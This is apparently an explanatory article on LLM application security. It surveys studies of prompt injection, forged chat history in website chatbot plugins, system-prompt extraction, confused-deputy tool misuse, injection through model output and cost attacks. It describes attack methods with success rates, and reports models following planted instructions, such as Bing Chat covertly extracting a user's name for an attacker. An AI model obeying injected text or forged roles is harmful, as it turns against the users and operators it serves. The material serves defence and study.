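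Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. According to VentureBeat, an earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, broke down results by type of work and number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

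Opus 4.6 is the same model that scored 100 percent against tool text in IH-Benchmark. Both results can be right, since the attacks and settings differ, but a developer who had seen only the benchmark would have badly misjudged how the model behaves at a graphical interface. For the same reason, comparing OpenAI's 97.13 percent with Anthropic's figures doesn't show which company's model is safer.

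### Why a high score is not a boundary

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. On this assumption, a model that resists 99 percent of attempts has about a 95 percent chance of giving in at least once in 300 attempts. A customer with a simple script could send 300 messages in an afternoon. A reviewer might need to post only once and wait for 300 customers to ask about the lantern. Repetition doesn't help against an ordinary access check, because if the shop's code correctly refuses to look up a stranger's order, it will refuse the same request every time.

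The human attacks on GPT-5-Mini allow a rough check of the formula:

| Model | Success per attempt (%) | Average attempts per task | Tasks lost, by the formula (%) | Tasks lost, in fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.5 | 33 | 39 | 36.2 |
| With hierarchy training | 0.4 | 52 | 19 | 11.7 |
| With training and monitor | 0.2 | 43 | 8 | 7.1 |

The formula overestimates the success rate each time, and by much more for Opus 4.6. At 17.8 percent per attempt, it predicts near-certain success within about 25 attempts, yet more than a fifth of attacks were still failing after 200. This is probably because $p$ varies between tasks. Some tasks are easy to attack, so attacks on them succeed early, while others resist almost any attack. Repeated failure therefore suggests that the next attempt will probably fail too.

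If one malicious review in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who posts a single review and waits for 300 customers still has only a 1 percent chance of success, while an attacker who posts 300 different reviews has a 95 percent chance. System-card figures such as 97.13 percent are averages over many test cases, so they don't show which of these situations a developer is in.

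Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. Human attackers and attacking models both learn from their failures, so $p$ can rise from one attempt to the next. A successful attack also carries over to other targets. Most of the website chatbots whose prompts Kaya and colleagues recovered used small variations on one template, so an attack that worked against one shop would have a good chance against another with the same plugin and model.

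## How do developers weaken the boundaries when they build?

An LLM can rank instructions correctly only if the application labels them correctly. The model can't check who wrote a message, so it depends on the role the application attaches to it. If the camping shop's software labels a customer's message as the shopkeeper's, even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will give the customer the shopkeeper's authority.

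Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, eight let visitors forge parts of the conversation, and 15 collected a website's text without separating the owner's words from those of visitors.

### How the researchers tested the plugins

Kaya and colleagues began with WordPress, the most widely used software for managing websites. A search of its plugin marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots returned 116 results. They dropped any that had fewer than 50 installations, weren't LLM chatbots, couldn't draw on a site's own content, or that they couldn't run themselves, which left seven. They found ten more through search engines and comparison articles, and most of these were paid services that work on any website. They left out another three, found on about 300 sites, because these had no free or short-term plan.

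The researchers installed each plugin on a test site, filled the site with product pages, and inspected the traffic between the browser and the chatbot. For the WordPress plugins, they used OpenAI's logs to find which role each plugin gave to retrieved text. They had no access to the logs for nine of the ten other plugins, so they configured the chatbot to disclose details of its context, asked it directly for five different products, and took the majority answer. The findings for those nine, which include the most popular plugin, are therefore a little less certain.

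The researchers were more cautious on other people's websites. They exploited the flaw in conversation history on 300 randomly chosen live sites to collect the system prompts described earlier. Every request included their contact details, site owners could opt out, and the team didn't share the data. The requests changed only the chatbots' logs. The researchers counted the tools in use from information that the most popular plugin leaked, without triggering any. They tested attacks through reviews and tools only in a simulated shop, so the study doesn't show how many live sites those attacks would have worked on.

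### Conversation history that the visitor can rewrite

The model doesn't store the conversation between messages, so something else has to. Three of the plugins kept a connection open for the whole chat, which preserved the history automatically. The other 14 used ordinary web requests, each independent of the last. Some of these kept the history on a server, but eight left it in the visitor's browser, which sent all or part of it back with every new message. Those eight plugins ran on about 8,000 of the 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive.

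Keeping the history in the browser would have been safe enough if the server had checked it on return, but none of the eight plugins did this. Visitors can change anything their own browser sends, so they could rewrite the assistant's earlier replies or add replies it never gave. In the camping shop, a customer could make it appear that the assistant had already approved a $50 refund. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages. The shopkeeper's real system prompt remained in the context, but the forged one had the same rank.

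Early results from the live sites show how much this helps an attacker. Asking for the system prompt without a forged message worked on 1 percent of the sites. Adding a forged system message raised that to 56 percent, and adding a forged assistant message raised it to 55 percent.

Forging the assistant's words worked about as well as forging the developer's, even though Microsoft's security guidance for a framework for building AI agents rates only the system role as trusted and treats assistant messages as untrusted. The model can't distinguish a forged reply from a real one, and it presumably tends to continue in line with what it appears to have said already.

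Ordinary code can enforce this boundary, unlike the separation of instructions from data. The server can keep the history, or sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any message whose signature doesn't match. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports that checks on stored history caught all 126 alterations for each model, with no false alarms. The checks are reliable because they only establish whether the text has changed and don't interpret it.

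The check also can't stop a customer from openly telling the assistant to ignore its rules, because that message is authentic. Giovanny and colleagues also tried filters against such commands. The filters blocked every command with telltale formatting, but when the researchers rephrased the commands without it, 48 to 50 percent succeeded, about the same rate as with no filter.

### Reviews with the shopkeeper's authority

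Most shops want their chatbot to answer from the website's own pages, and 15 of the 17 plugins had a tool to collect that text automatically. These tools keep all the visible words but remove the page's structure. The layout of the lantern's page shows a person where the shop's description ends and the reviews begin, but the model receives only the text. Many plugins repeat the collection on a schedule, and some can copy the page a visitor is viewing straight into the model's context, so a new review can reach the model before anyone at the shop has read it.

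The plugins then had to assign this mixture a role. Providers train their models to trust text in the tool role least, but only one of the 15 plugins used that role. Three put retrieved text in the user role, four in the assistant role and seven in the system role. Those seven, which included the two most popular plugins, accounted for about 12,900 of the 17,474 sites found in April 2025. So on roughly three-quarters of the sites, a review that reached the chatbot would have had the same authority as the shopkeeper's instructions.

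Kaya and colleagues suggest that some developers may deliberately add retrieved text to the system prompt to make sure the model uses it. That would be reasonable for the shop's own product descriptions, which the assistant should rely on, but it becomes dangerous when the text includes reviews by strangers.

Reviews reached the chatbots of 13 of the 100 online shops that the researchers sampled. Of the 100 shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages, so the 13 are more than a third of the shops with visible reviews. The true number and share are probably higher, because the researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The test didn't look for forum posts, guest articles or support threads, which could reach a chatbot in the same way.

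### What a wrong label does to the model

The simulated shop sold water bottles, and its assistant ran on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kaya and colleagues gave it three system prompts based on ones they had collected from live sites. The loose prompt told the assistant to act as a sales agent. The strict prompt also told it to do nothing outside its role, and a stricter version specifically banned writing code.

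They then tried to make the assistant do three things that it shouldn't: reveal its system prompt, write a computer program, and misuse a notification tool. The shop had set up this tool to alert a particular staff channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attack tried to make it send a link of the attacker's choosing to a channel that the whole organisation reads. The researchers ran each combination ten times. These are the average success rates over the 11 models:

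| Attacker's goal | Role of the malicious message | Loose prompt (%) | Strict prompt (%) | Strict prompt banning code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a program written | User | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Have a program written | Assistant (forged) | 59 | 38 | 15 |
| Obtain the system prompt | User | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Obtain the system prompt | Assistant (forged) | 41 | 38 | 42 |
| Misuse the notification tool | User | 37 | 38 | 37 |
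| Misuse the notification tool | Assistant (forged) | 48 | 67 | 71 |

Only the five OpenAI models accepted a forged system message as well. With the loose prompt, they wrote the program in 98 percent of runs after a forged system message and never after a user message. The rate for forged system messages fell to 62 percent with the strict prompt and 24 percent with the explicit ban on code.

Kaya and colleagues report that unauthorised tasks such as coding succeed 25 to 100 percent of the time with broken roles, compared with 0 to 25 percent with intact ones. They also estimate that forged history makes unintended behaviour three to eight times easier to elicit. These ranges are fair rough guides, but some individual results fall outside them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, wrote the program every time with its roles intact and the loose prompt. For tool misuse, a forged assistant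 message less than doubled the average success rate, partly because the Google models already complied every time with an ordinary user message.

Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the notification tool in 30 runs when the malicious instructions came in a message labeled as the user's, but it misused the tool in all 30 runs when they came in a forged message labeled as the assistant's. A developer who had tested this model only by typing into the chat window would have concluded that it was safe.

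Kaya and colleagues attribute such results to how providers train models to follow the instruction hierarchy. A model learns from examples in which a user tries to override the developer and the user's messages are correctly labeled. That training does not cover conversations with false labels. When a system message is forged, the training is arguably working as intended, because the model has learned to obey system messages.

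The strict prompts did little against tool misuse, as the last two rows of the table show. An instruction to stay in role rules out writing a program, which is plainly not a sales agent's job. But sending notifications is part of the job, so the instruction doesn't rule out an attack that changes only their content and destination. The strict prompts also didn't change the tool instructions, which the plugin supplied in a separate block.

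### Where to put the reviews

In another experiment, an innocent customer asked about a bottle, and the application retrieved a passage containing a malicious review. The review was designed to make the assistant search the web for a competing brand and show the customer the results. Kaya and colleagues varied where the application placed the retrieved text.

Across prompts and formats, the attack succeeded in 28 to 41 percent of runs on average when the application added the text to the end of the system prompt, and in 6 to 13 percent when it used the tool role. The difference was much larger for some of the more capable models. For Sonnet 4, the success rate was 70 to 90 percent with the system prompt and 0 to 10 percent with the tool role. Smaller models were often less likely to follow the review in the system prompt, perhaps because they were worse at following added instructions of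 any kind.

This result seems to contradict Gros and Gleave, who found that the tool role often made models easier to fool. But Kaya and colleagues tested whether the assistant would carry out a command in a review, whereas many of the texts that fooled Gros and Gleave's judges made false claims. Both results can hold if the tool role makes models less likely to follow commands but no less likely to believe false claims. The tool role is therefore still the best place for a shop to put reviews, which agrees with Anthropic's advice to developers that its Claude models treat tool results as untrusted data.

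The researchers also tried enclosing the retrieved text in tags that marked it as data. This helped moderately on average, and OpenAI's models benefited most. But with the text in the tool role, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the malicious review more often with the tags (60 to 80 percent of runs) than without them (20 to 50 percent).

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models follow the hierarchy more reliably, so developers shouldn't expect these exact rates today. The attacks were also simple. For each goal, the researchers drafted five versions and kept the one that worked best in a small trial. An attacker with a real incentive might put in far more effort.

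Better models don't correct a wrong label, and one recent change may make forgery easier. In the study, Anthropic's and Google's models allowed only one system message, at the top level, so a forged one usually produced an error. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family now accept further system messages partway through a conversation. The feature lets developers update instructions during a long task. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that Claude treats these messages as coming from the application's operator and user messages as coming from the end user. A developer who passes on unchecked history and upgrades to one of these models could therefore unknowingly lose the protection that the error provided.

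### Missing logs and partial repairs

None of the eight plugins with the history flaw showed any sign of forged messages in the site owner's dashboard. Thirteen of the 15 plugins that collected website text didn't show in the dashboard which passages the chatbot had retrieved. If the camping shop's assistant began recommending a rival's lanterns, the shopkeeper would see the customer's innocent question and the assistant's strange reply, but not the review that led to it. The LLM provider's logs sometimes contained the full record, but the shopkeeper would have to know to look there.

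Kaya and colleagues told the developers of the eight plugins about the history flaw in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the most popular plugin had moved its message handling to the server and added stricter prompts that ban coding. The developer of the second most popular objected that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and left the flaw in place, but began logging a warning when it detected a forged message. The others had not replied or had not yet acted when the paper came out.

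This fix protected more than half of the affected sites because the repaired plugin had so many users. In the April 2025 counts, about 5,700 sites still used one of the other seven plugins. The researchers also warned the two leading developers about reviews, and neither did anything about them.

They also found several simpler mistakes. Four plugins exposed the owner's system prompt as readable text. Another connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the API key, the password for the site's paid account, on more than 130 sites. Its developer only partly fixed this, even after a second notice. The two most popular WordPress plugins each had more than ten conventional vulnerabilities on record, so security researchers had clearly been examining them, but nobody had reported the history flaw in nearly two years.

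Kaya and colleagues built two prototype defences, both meant to be cheap enough for a small plugin company. One separates visitors' text from the owner's before it reaches the chatbot's index. Websites usually keep reviews in their own part of the page's code, so an LLM looks for usernames, dates, star ratings and similar signs, and the software marks the whole section around them. The owner can leave that section out or handle it more carefully. On 30 pages from ten real shops, the defence found the right sections every time, with one false positive, and cost about five cents a page.

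The other defence uses an LLM to rewrite a tool's instructions with explicit limits, for example that the notification tool may use only the channel and topics the owner has set. This cut attack success by 40 to 75 percent. But the limits are still text, which the model might not follow. The shop's code could enforce the same rule by rejecting every other channel, regardless of the model's output.

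The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 security conference noted that it didn't show how well either defence withstood strong attacks designed to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues broke many published defences with such attacks, so the 40 to 75 percent is probably optimistic.

### Do larger companies make the same mistakes?

Kaya and colleagues excluded enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom partly on the grounds that they are generally less prone to these risks, but didn't test that assumption. A company with a security team may well check its conversation history more carefully, but at least one large company didn't.

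Willing (2025), in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, describes a test of the train operator's chatbot by the security company Pen Test Partners. As with the eight plugins, the browser sent the whole conversation with every message. To guard against tampering, Eurostar's system signed messages that had passed a content check. But the server verified only the newest signature, so a visitor could alter earlier messages and the server would pass them to the model as genuine. The tester got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

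Pen Test Partners first reported the problems in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. Eurostar had since handed its reporting programme to an outside company and at first could not find the report. At one point Eurostar suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail. It fixed the flaws before the findings became public in December.

The harm was small. The test exposed no other customer's data, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* notes that Eurostar hadn't connected the chatbot to its customer database. mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing LLM applications, argues that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities, because nobody showed that an attacker could reach someone else's data or do anything unauthorised. That is a fair objection to calling the episode a serious breach, but the episode is still useful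 evidence about design, because the same mistake would matter much more in a chatbot that could change bookings.

One case doesn't show how common the error is among large companies, or whether Zendesk or Intercom have made it. The evidence is better for the general toolkits that developers use to build their own assistants, several of which had to deal with the same problem in 2026. AI SDK, a toolkit for JavaScript programmers, let developers pass in a list of messages of any role. The security company Aikido reports that every version up to 6.0.169 silently accepted system messages in that list, which was dangerous if an application filled the list directly from a user's request. The next version warned about them, and according to AI SDK's current documentation, the toolkit rejects them unless the developer chooses to allow them.

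Microsoft's guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects web pages to AI agents, lists the message list as one of the two main routes for prompt injection when an application exposes the agent directly to browsers. Microsoft recommends putting a trusted server between them, so that the browser supplies little more than what the user typed and the server sets the roles, the history and the list of tools. A customer can still type a malicious request into the camping shop's chat window, but the model will receive it labelled as a user message.

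Developers can also mislabel text without any forgery. Suppose the shop lets customers choose a personality for the assistant and inserts their choice into the system prompt. A customer could then type instructions instead of a personality. GitHub's *System prompt injection* describes a check that searches code for this pattern and reports it as an error. GitHub advises developers to send such text in the user role or to accept only choices from a fixed list.

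The consequences can be worse when an agent has tools. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns developers using its Python toolkit that a forged tool request in the history can make the application run the tool without calling the model. The attacker chooses the tool and its inputs, and training the model to follow the instruction hierarchy would not help.

Pydantic AI, another Python toolkit, did try to remove tool requests that the model had never made. According to *CVE-2026-65975*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an error made this screening unreliable in some versions. The developers fixed it in versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0.

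## What can a hostile user obtain through an application?

A hostile customer can forge the conversation history if the camping shop's software allows it, or argue with the assistant until it complies. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, a guide by a security-testing company, advises developers to assume that a user can obtain anything the model can read and trigger any action it can take. For the shop, that means assuming she can obtain the assistant's hidden instructions and other customers' details, and trigger refunds. She may also be able to attack the software that processes the assistant's replies, or run up the shop's bill.

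### Hidden instructions

Developers don't normally show users the system prompt, and many tell the model to keep it private. To test how well that works, Wei and colleagues sorted a list of 100,000 custom GPTs into three groups by popularity and drew a random sample of 10,000. Between July and October 2024, they tried to get each sampled GPT's instructions in up to three stages. A program first made plain requests. If those failed, it disguised the purpose of the request, and the researchers revised some of these attempts by hand. If those also failed, they tried to reconstruct the instructions from a longer conversation about what the GPT did.

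Plain requests revealed the instructions of 95.1 percent of the GPTs tested, and disguised requests raised the total to 98.8 percent. The researchers reconstructed the instructions of about half of the remaining 1.2 percent.

The researchers didn't have the original instructions, so they checked the results indirectly. They counted a reply only if it contained the sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every custom GPT's instructions. For 500 of the GPTs that had revealed their instructions in response to plain requests, they asked in three different ways and got nearly identical text about 80 percent of the time. They also built copies of 50 GPTs from recovered instructions. The copies' answers scored 0.814 for similarity in meaning to the originals' answers, compared with 0.825 between two answers from the same original. Invented instructions would be unlikely to pass these checks. The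 last-stage reconstructions are less certain, since copies built from them matched the originals less well.

Of the 10,000 GPTs, 2,157 had instructions with defensive wording, such as an order never to reveal them. Plain requests still extracted the instructions from 77.5 percent of these, and only 2.5 percent revealed nothing. The paper's totals imply that every GPT without such wording revealed its instructions in response to plain requests, so the wording helps somewhat. Longer wording, with examples of forbidden requests and a set reply to them, protected the instructions better. But some GPTs still revealed their instructions in response to a request that those instructions specifically prohibited.

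Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report recovering hidden prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested. This result is less certain than it appears, because they counted a success whenever different attempts produced similar text, and training alone might make a model describe itself consistently, even without a hidden prompt. In a separate experiment with known prompts, telling the model not to reveal its instructions reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6.0 percent.

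Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that system prompts are harder to extract from more complex applications. They tried an existing method on 150 prompts, ranging from 100-token character descriptions to commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. The recovered text was less accurate when prompts were longer and more structured, and when the application showed users only the final answer. Their own improved method recovered more, so a developer shouldn't count on a long prompt staying private. They also point out that common measures of accuracy can mislead. On one measure, a sentence saying that an assistant must refuse to open the user's calendar scored 84 out of 100 for similarity to a sentence saying that it should open it.

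Developers can also watch for extraction attempts. A question about the assistant's guidelines may be innocent, but a user who rewords it ten times is probably trying to extract them. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a filter that compares each message with earlier ones in the same session. Against two automated attacks that adapt to the assistant's replies, it held exact leaks to at most 1 percent and leaks by a looser measure to 9 percent. It also flagged up to 3.4 percent of innocent messages. Nayan and colleagues caution that a lower measured leak rate doesn't prove that a prompt will stay confidential, and they didn't test attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

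### Does a leaked prompt matter?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Its 2025 list for LLM applications included "system prompt leakage", which the August 2026 edition replaced with "hidden context exposure" (OWASP, 2026).

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the old name suggested too narrow a problem. The context also contains tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and other text users aren't meant to see, any of which an attacker may be able to extract. In the camping shop, that might include the inputs the refund function accepts, or the supplier's price list if it got into the index. The new entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks easier. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of an attacker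 who extracts only the tool descriptions, which contain no password but reveal which functions to target.

Leaked prompts are largely harmless, since most of the website prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered were lightly edited templates. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that disclosure isn't the real risk, and that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application.

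The harm depends partly on what the application relies on the prompt to do. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit. If the bank's software rejects anything larger, a customer who learns the limit still can't exceed it. If the limit exists only in the prompt, she might persuade the model to ignore it even without seeing the exact wording, so keeping the prompt private would not fix the flaw. The same is true of the shop's $30 refund limit.

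Passwords are different because anyone who reads one can use it without further help from the model. The 2026 paper *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* argues for keeping them out of the context altogether. It cites the security company GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million passwords, keys and similar secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2024, 25 percent more than the year before. The count doesn't include prompts, but developers who leave keys in public code may well leave them in prompts too.

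Even a prompt that contains no secrets can be worth stealing if it makes up most of the product. Wei and colleagues built copies that behaved much like the originals, and a rival could do the same. They also found 12 pairs of GPTs by different builders with almost identical instructions, though they couldn't establish that anyone had obtained the instructions through a leak.

Li and colleagues propose measuring directly how much a leak helps an attacker. In simplified notation, the value of a recovered prompt $p'$ is

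$$U(p') = S(p') - S_0$$

where $S(p')$ is the success rate of some later attack, such as a prompt injection, by someone who has the recovered prompt, and $S_0$ is the rate without it. If $U$ is zero, the leak was harmless as far as that attack is concerned. On this measure, their method improved on earlier ones by an average of 6.0 percent for a chatbot and 30.5 percent for agents that operate phones, websites and computers. This suggests that an accurate copy of the prompt is worth more when the application can act, although it compares extraction methods and doesn't show how often a typical leak does damage.

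### Other people's data and the shop's tools

The assistant needs a login to look up orders. The simplest choice is a service account, which belongs to the application rather than to a person and can typically read every customer's orders. The shopkeeper then adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to discuss only the customer's own orders. Only the model's adherence to this instruction then prevents one customer from reading another's address.

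Include Security illustrates the problem with an imaginary support chatbot that can reset users' access tokens, which work like passwords. Its prompt includes a rule that users may reset only their own. A user named Eve misleads the chatbot about who wants the reset, and it gives her a new token for Bob's account. As in other confused deputy attacks, the request succeeds because it comes from a trusted program, in this case a chatbot with permission to reset anyone's token.

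In the safer version, the chatbot works with the user's own permissions. The model produces only the name of the action. The application's code then attaches the credential from Eve's login without putting it in the model's context, and the account system checks the credential. Eve can still deceive the model, but she can reset only her own token, which she was already allowed to do.

The two designs would work out like this in the shop:

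| What the customer asks for | With one powerful service account | With the customer's own permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Her own order | She gets it | She gets it |
| Another customer's order | She gets it if she deceives the model | The order system refuses |
| A new delivery address on someone else's parcel | She gets it if she deceives the model and the account can edit orders | The order system refuses |
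| A $500 refund | She gets it if she deceives the model and no code enforces the limit | The payment system refuses, as it would any refund she tried to issue herself |

Giving the assistant only a customer's permissions doesn't work for the last row, because customers can't issue refunds to themselves. The shop has to give it some extra authority and check in code that the order belongs to this customer, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is $30 or less. A customer could still lie about a flickering lantern, as she could to a human employee, but she could gain at most $30 per order.

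Include Security prefers to keep such functions away from the model where possible and use it to explain to users how to do the job themselves. Where the model needs them, the company recommends that the application require the user to confirm each action on screen, outside the conversation. Confirmation protects users when the model misinterprets a request or is manipulated by someone else, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the harmful action.

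OWASP uses the term excessive agency for giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to give the model fewer tools, make each tool do less, and reduce its permissions. This advice applies to the notification tool in Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop, which needed to reach one staff channel but could post to others.

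Permission checks in the order system don't protect data that the application has mixed elsewhere. For example, a plugin company might store many shops' documents in a single search index. SC Media warns, in an article produced with OWASP, that attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents in shared systems like this, even when everyone has to log in.

### Output that other software acts on

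Besides using tools as the developer designed them, an attacker can try to make the model write something that another program will treat as a command. OWASP calls it "improper output handling" when an application passes on the model's output without proper checks.

Databases are the best-studied case. A developer can let the model turn customers' questions into SQL and run whatever it produces, instead of writing an order lookup. This makes the assistant far more flexible but gives up the protection of a parameterised query, because the model writes the command's structure as well as its values.

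In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested this design on a small job-listings site. They built its chatbot with LangChain, a popular toolkit for LLM applications, and gave the chatbot full access to the database. With the toolkit's standard prompt, a user could read the whole table of users, change records or delete tables just by asking. The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt, but were able to get around them. Text they planted in a database record also influenced the chatbot's answers to other users. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times. Six worked every time, and the seventh worked every time on one type of chatbot and 60 percent of the time on another. The main tests used GPT-3.5, but the attacks also worked on the other models that could write valid queries.

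Current models would probably refuse some of the cruder requests. That doesn't make the design safe, because the model has no reliable way to tell whether the person asking to delete a record is entitled to do so. Pedro and colleagues tested four defences:

- restricting what the chatbot's database account can do
- rewriting each query before it runs, so that it covers only data the user may see
- having a second LLM check for signs of an attack
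- loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand, so that the model doesn't need to query it

Each defense covers a different part of the problem. For example, a read-only account stops a customer from deleting orders but not from reading other customers' orders. The second LLM is the least reliable defense, since an attacker may be able to deceive it too.

*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of LLM interfaces to databases, warns that attackers can extract confidential data through apparently harmless questions, and that fixed rules are poor at catching people who infer the answer from several results. Suppose the shop's assistant gives totals but not individual orders. If only one customer lives in a particular village, the total for that village reveals the amount of her order.

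Web pages raise a similar problem because browsers run code that they find in them. If a shop inserts its assistant's reply into a page without neutralising any markup, the browser may run code that an attacker got the model to write. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration of this in DeepSeek's chat service, where the code could read the user's login token. An attacker who does this in her own chat affects only herself, but if the application saves the reply, perhaps as a support ticket, and a member of staff opens it, the code runs in the employee's browser with whatever access the employee has.

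More seriously, a hostile user may be able to run commands on the application's server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed the model's reply to a template engine, a program that fills in the blanks in a page and can evaluate expressions in it. An attacker could run commands by getting the model to include the right expression in its reply. They also summarise an earlier study that traced paths from user input through the model to functions that execute code. The study found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 LLM frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

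According to one study, vulnerabilities in LLM applications usually come from a program that already accepted input with too few checks, and the LLM gives attackers a way to influence that program. To test this, the researchers built a ticketing application whose assistant could fetch web addresses, and tried to make it send requests that the server shouldn't have made. They ran the application with seven models, which differed substantially in how often they complied. Changing models might therefore reduce the risk, but the flaw in the application would remain, and a later change of model could make the attacks work again.

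Most of the remedies are old. The shop's page should display the assistant's reply as text, and the server should check any address before fetching it. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 entry also covers programs that automatically load images or other material from addresses in a model's output. Loading an address sends it to whoever runs the site, so if the address contains a customer's details, the site's operator receives them even if nobody clicks.

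### Computing at the shop's expense

A customer who gets nothing else can still cost the shop money. OWASP's term is unbounded consumption, and its 2026 edition emphasises that attackers can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Providers generally charge by the token, with one price for the text they receive and a higher one for the text the model writes. The cost of $n$ requests is

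$$C = n\,(t_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,c_{\text{out}})$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens in each direction and $c$ is the price of one. Real prices vary widely between models, so the following example assumes round figures of $1 per million tokens in and $5 per million tokens out, which are not any particular provider's prices. The attacker runs a script that sends very long messages and asks for very long answers.

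| Traffic | Requests per day | Tokens in, each | Tokens out, each | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 200 | 5,000 | 300 | $1.30 |
| Attacker, one request every five seconds | 17,280 | 100,000 | 4,000 | $2,073.60 |
| Attacker, held to 100 requests an hour | 2,400 | 100,000 | 4,000 | $288.00 |
| Attacker, held to 100 requests an hour and to shorter texts | 2,400 | 8,000 | 500 | $25.20 |

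At ten times the price, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. In its description of the 2026 entry, Invicti considers a limit on the number of requests insufficient, and the third row shows why. Each of this attacker's requests costs about 18 times as much as an ordinary customer's, so the shop also needs to limit tokens.

The cost of a long conversation grows roughly with the square of its length, because the application sends the whole history again with each message. If every exchange adds $t$ tokens, the application sends about $t\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens over $n$ exchanges. A chat of 100 exchanges with 500 tokens each contains 50,000 tokens, but the shop pays full price for about 2.5 million unless the provider discounts repeated text. Tools can multiply the cost again, since one message may lead to several tool calls and the model processes the context after each of them.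 Models that reason at length before answering add still more.

The shopkeeper can cap total spending, a measure Invicti lists among OWASP's recommendations. This limits the bill, but an attacker who uses up the day's budget makes the assistant unavailable to everyone else for the rest of the day. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP also recommends a quota for each source of requests, which would keep the assistant working for other customers. Quotas work best when customers have to log in. If the chatbot is open to any visitor, an attacker can pose as many different visitors, and the shop may have to choose between a larger bill and an assistant that sometimes stops working.

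## How does outside content turn an assistant against its user?

When a hostile customer attacks the camping shop's assistant from her own chat, access checks in the order system can limit her to her own orders. Those checks help much less when a stranger attacks a customer through the assistant. Suppose the stranger posts a malicious review that gets the assistant to look up the customer's delivery address. The order system correctly allows the request because it comes from the customer's own session and concerns her own order.

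An indirect injection like this one is a chain of four events:

1. An outsider writes text where the application will later read it, such as a review, a web page, an email or the description on a bank transfer.
2. The user asks the assistant something ordinary.
3. The application adds the outsider's text to the context, and the model follows instructions in it.
4. The result reaches the user as a misleading answer, leaves the system as stolen data, or changes something through a tool.

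The outsider acts only at the start and never has to log in to the shop or talk to its assistant. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link. The victim usually still has to use the assistant, or the application never fetches the attacker's text.

### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six groups: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

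The researchers tested information gathering, intrusion and one form of malware on a mock chat application built on OpenAI's models. The application could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes, but its tools returned only prepared content, so the attacks couldn't reach real systems. The researchers demonstrated fraud and manipulated content on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. For these attacks, they put instructions invisible to a human reader into pages on their own computers.

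In one Bing Chat session, hidden instructions gave the assistant the goal of learning the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. When the tester asked about the next day's weather, Bing Chat answered, then asked about the tester's plans and work. After the tester said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the tester to follow a link that could have sent the name to an attacker.

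In the mock application, a malicious email made the assistant forward its instructions to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same. Greshake and colleagues compare this to a computer worm. They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed similar text from a web page.

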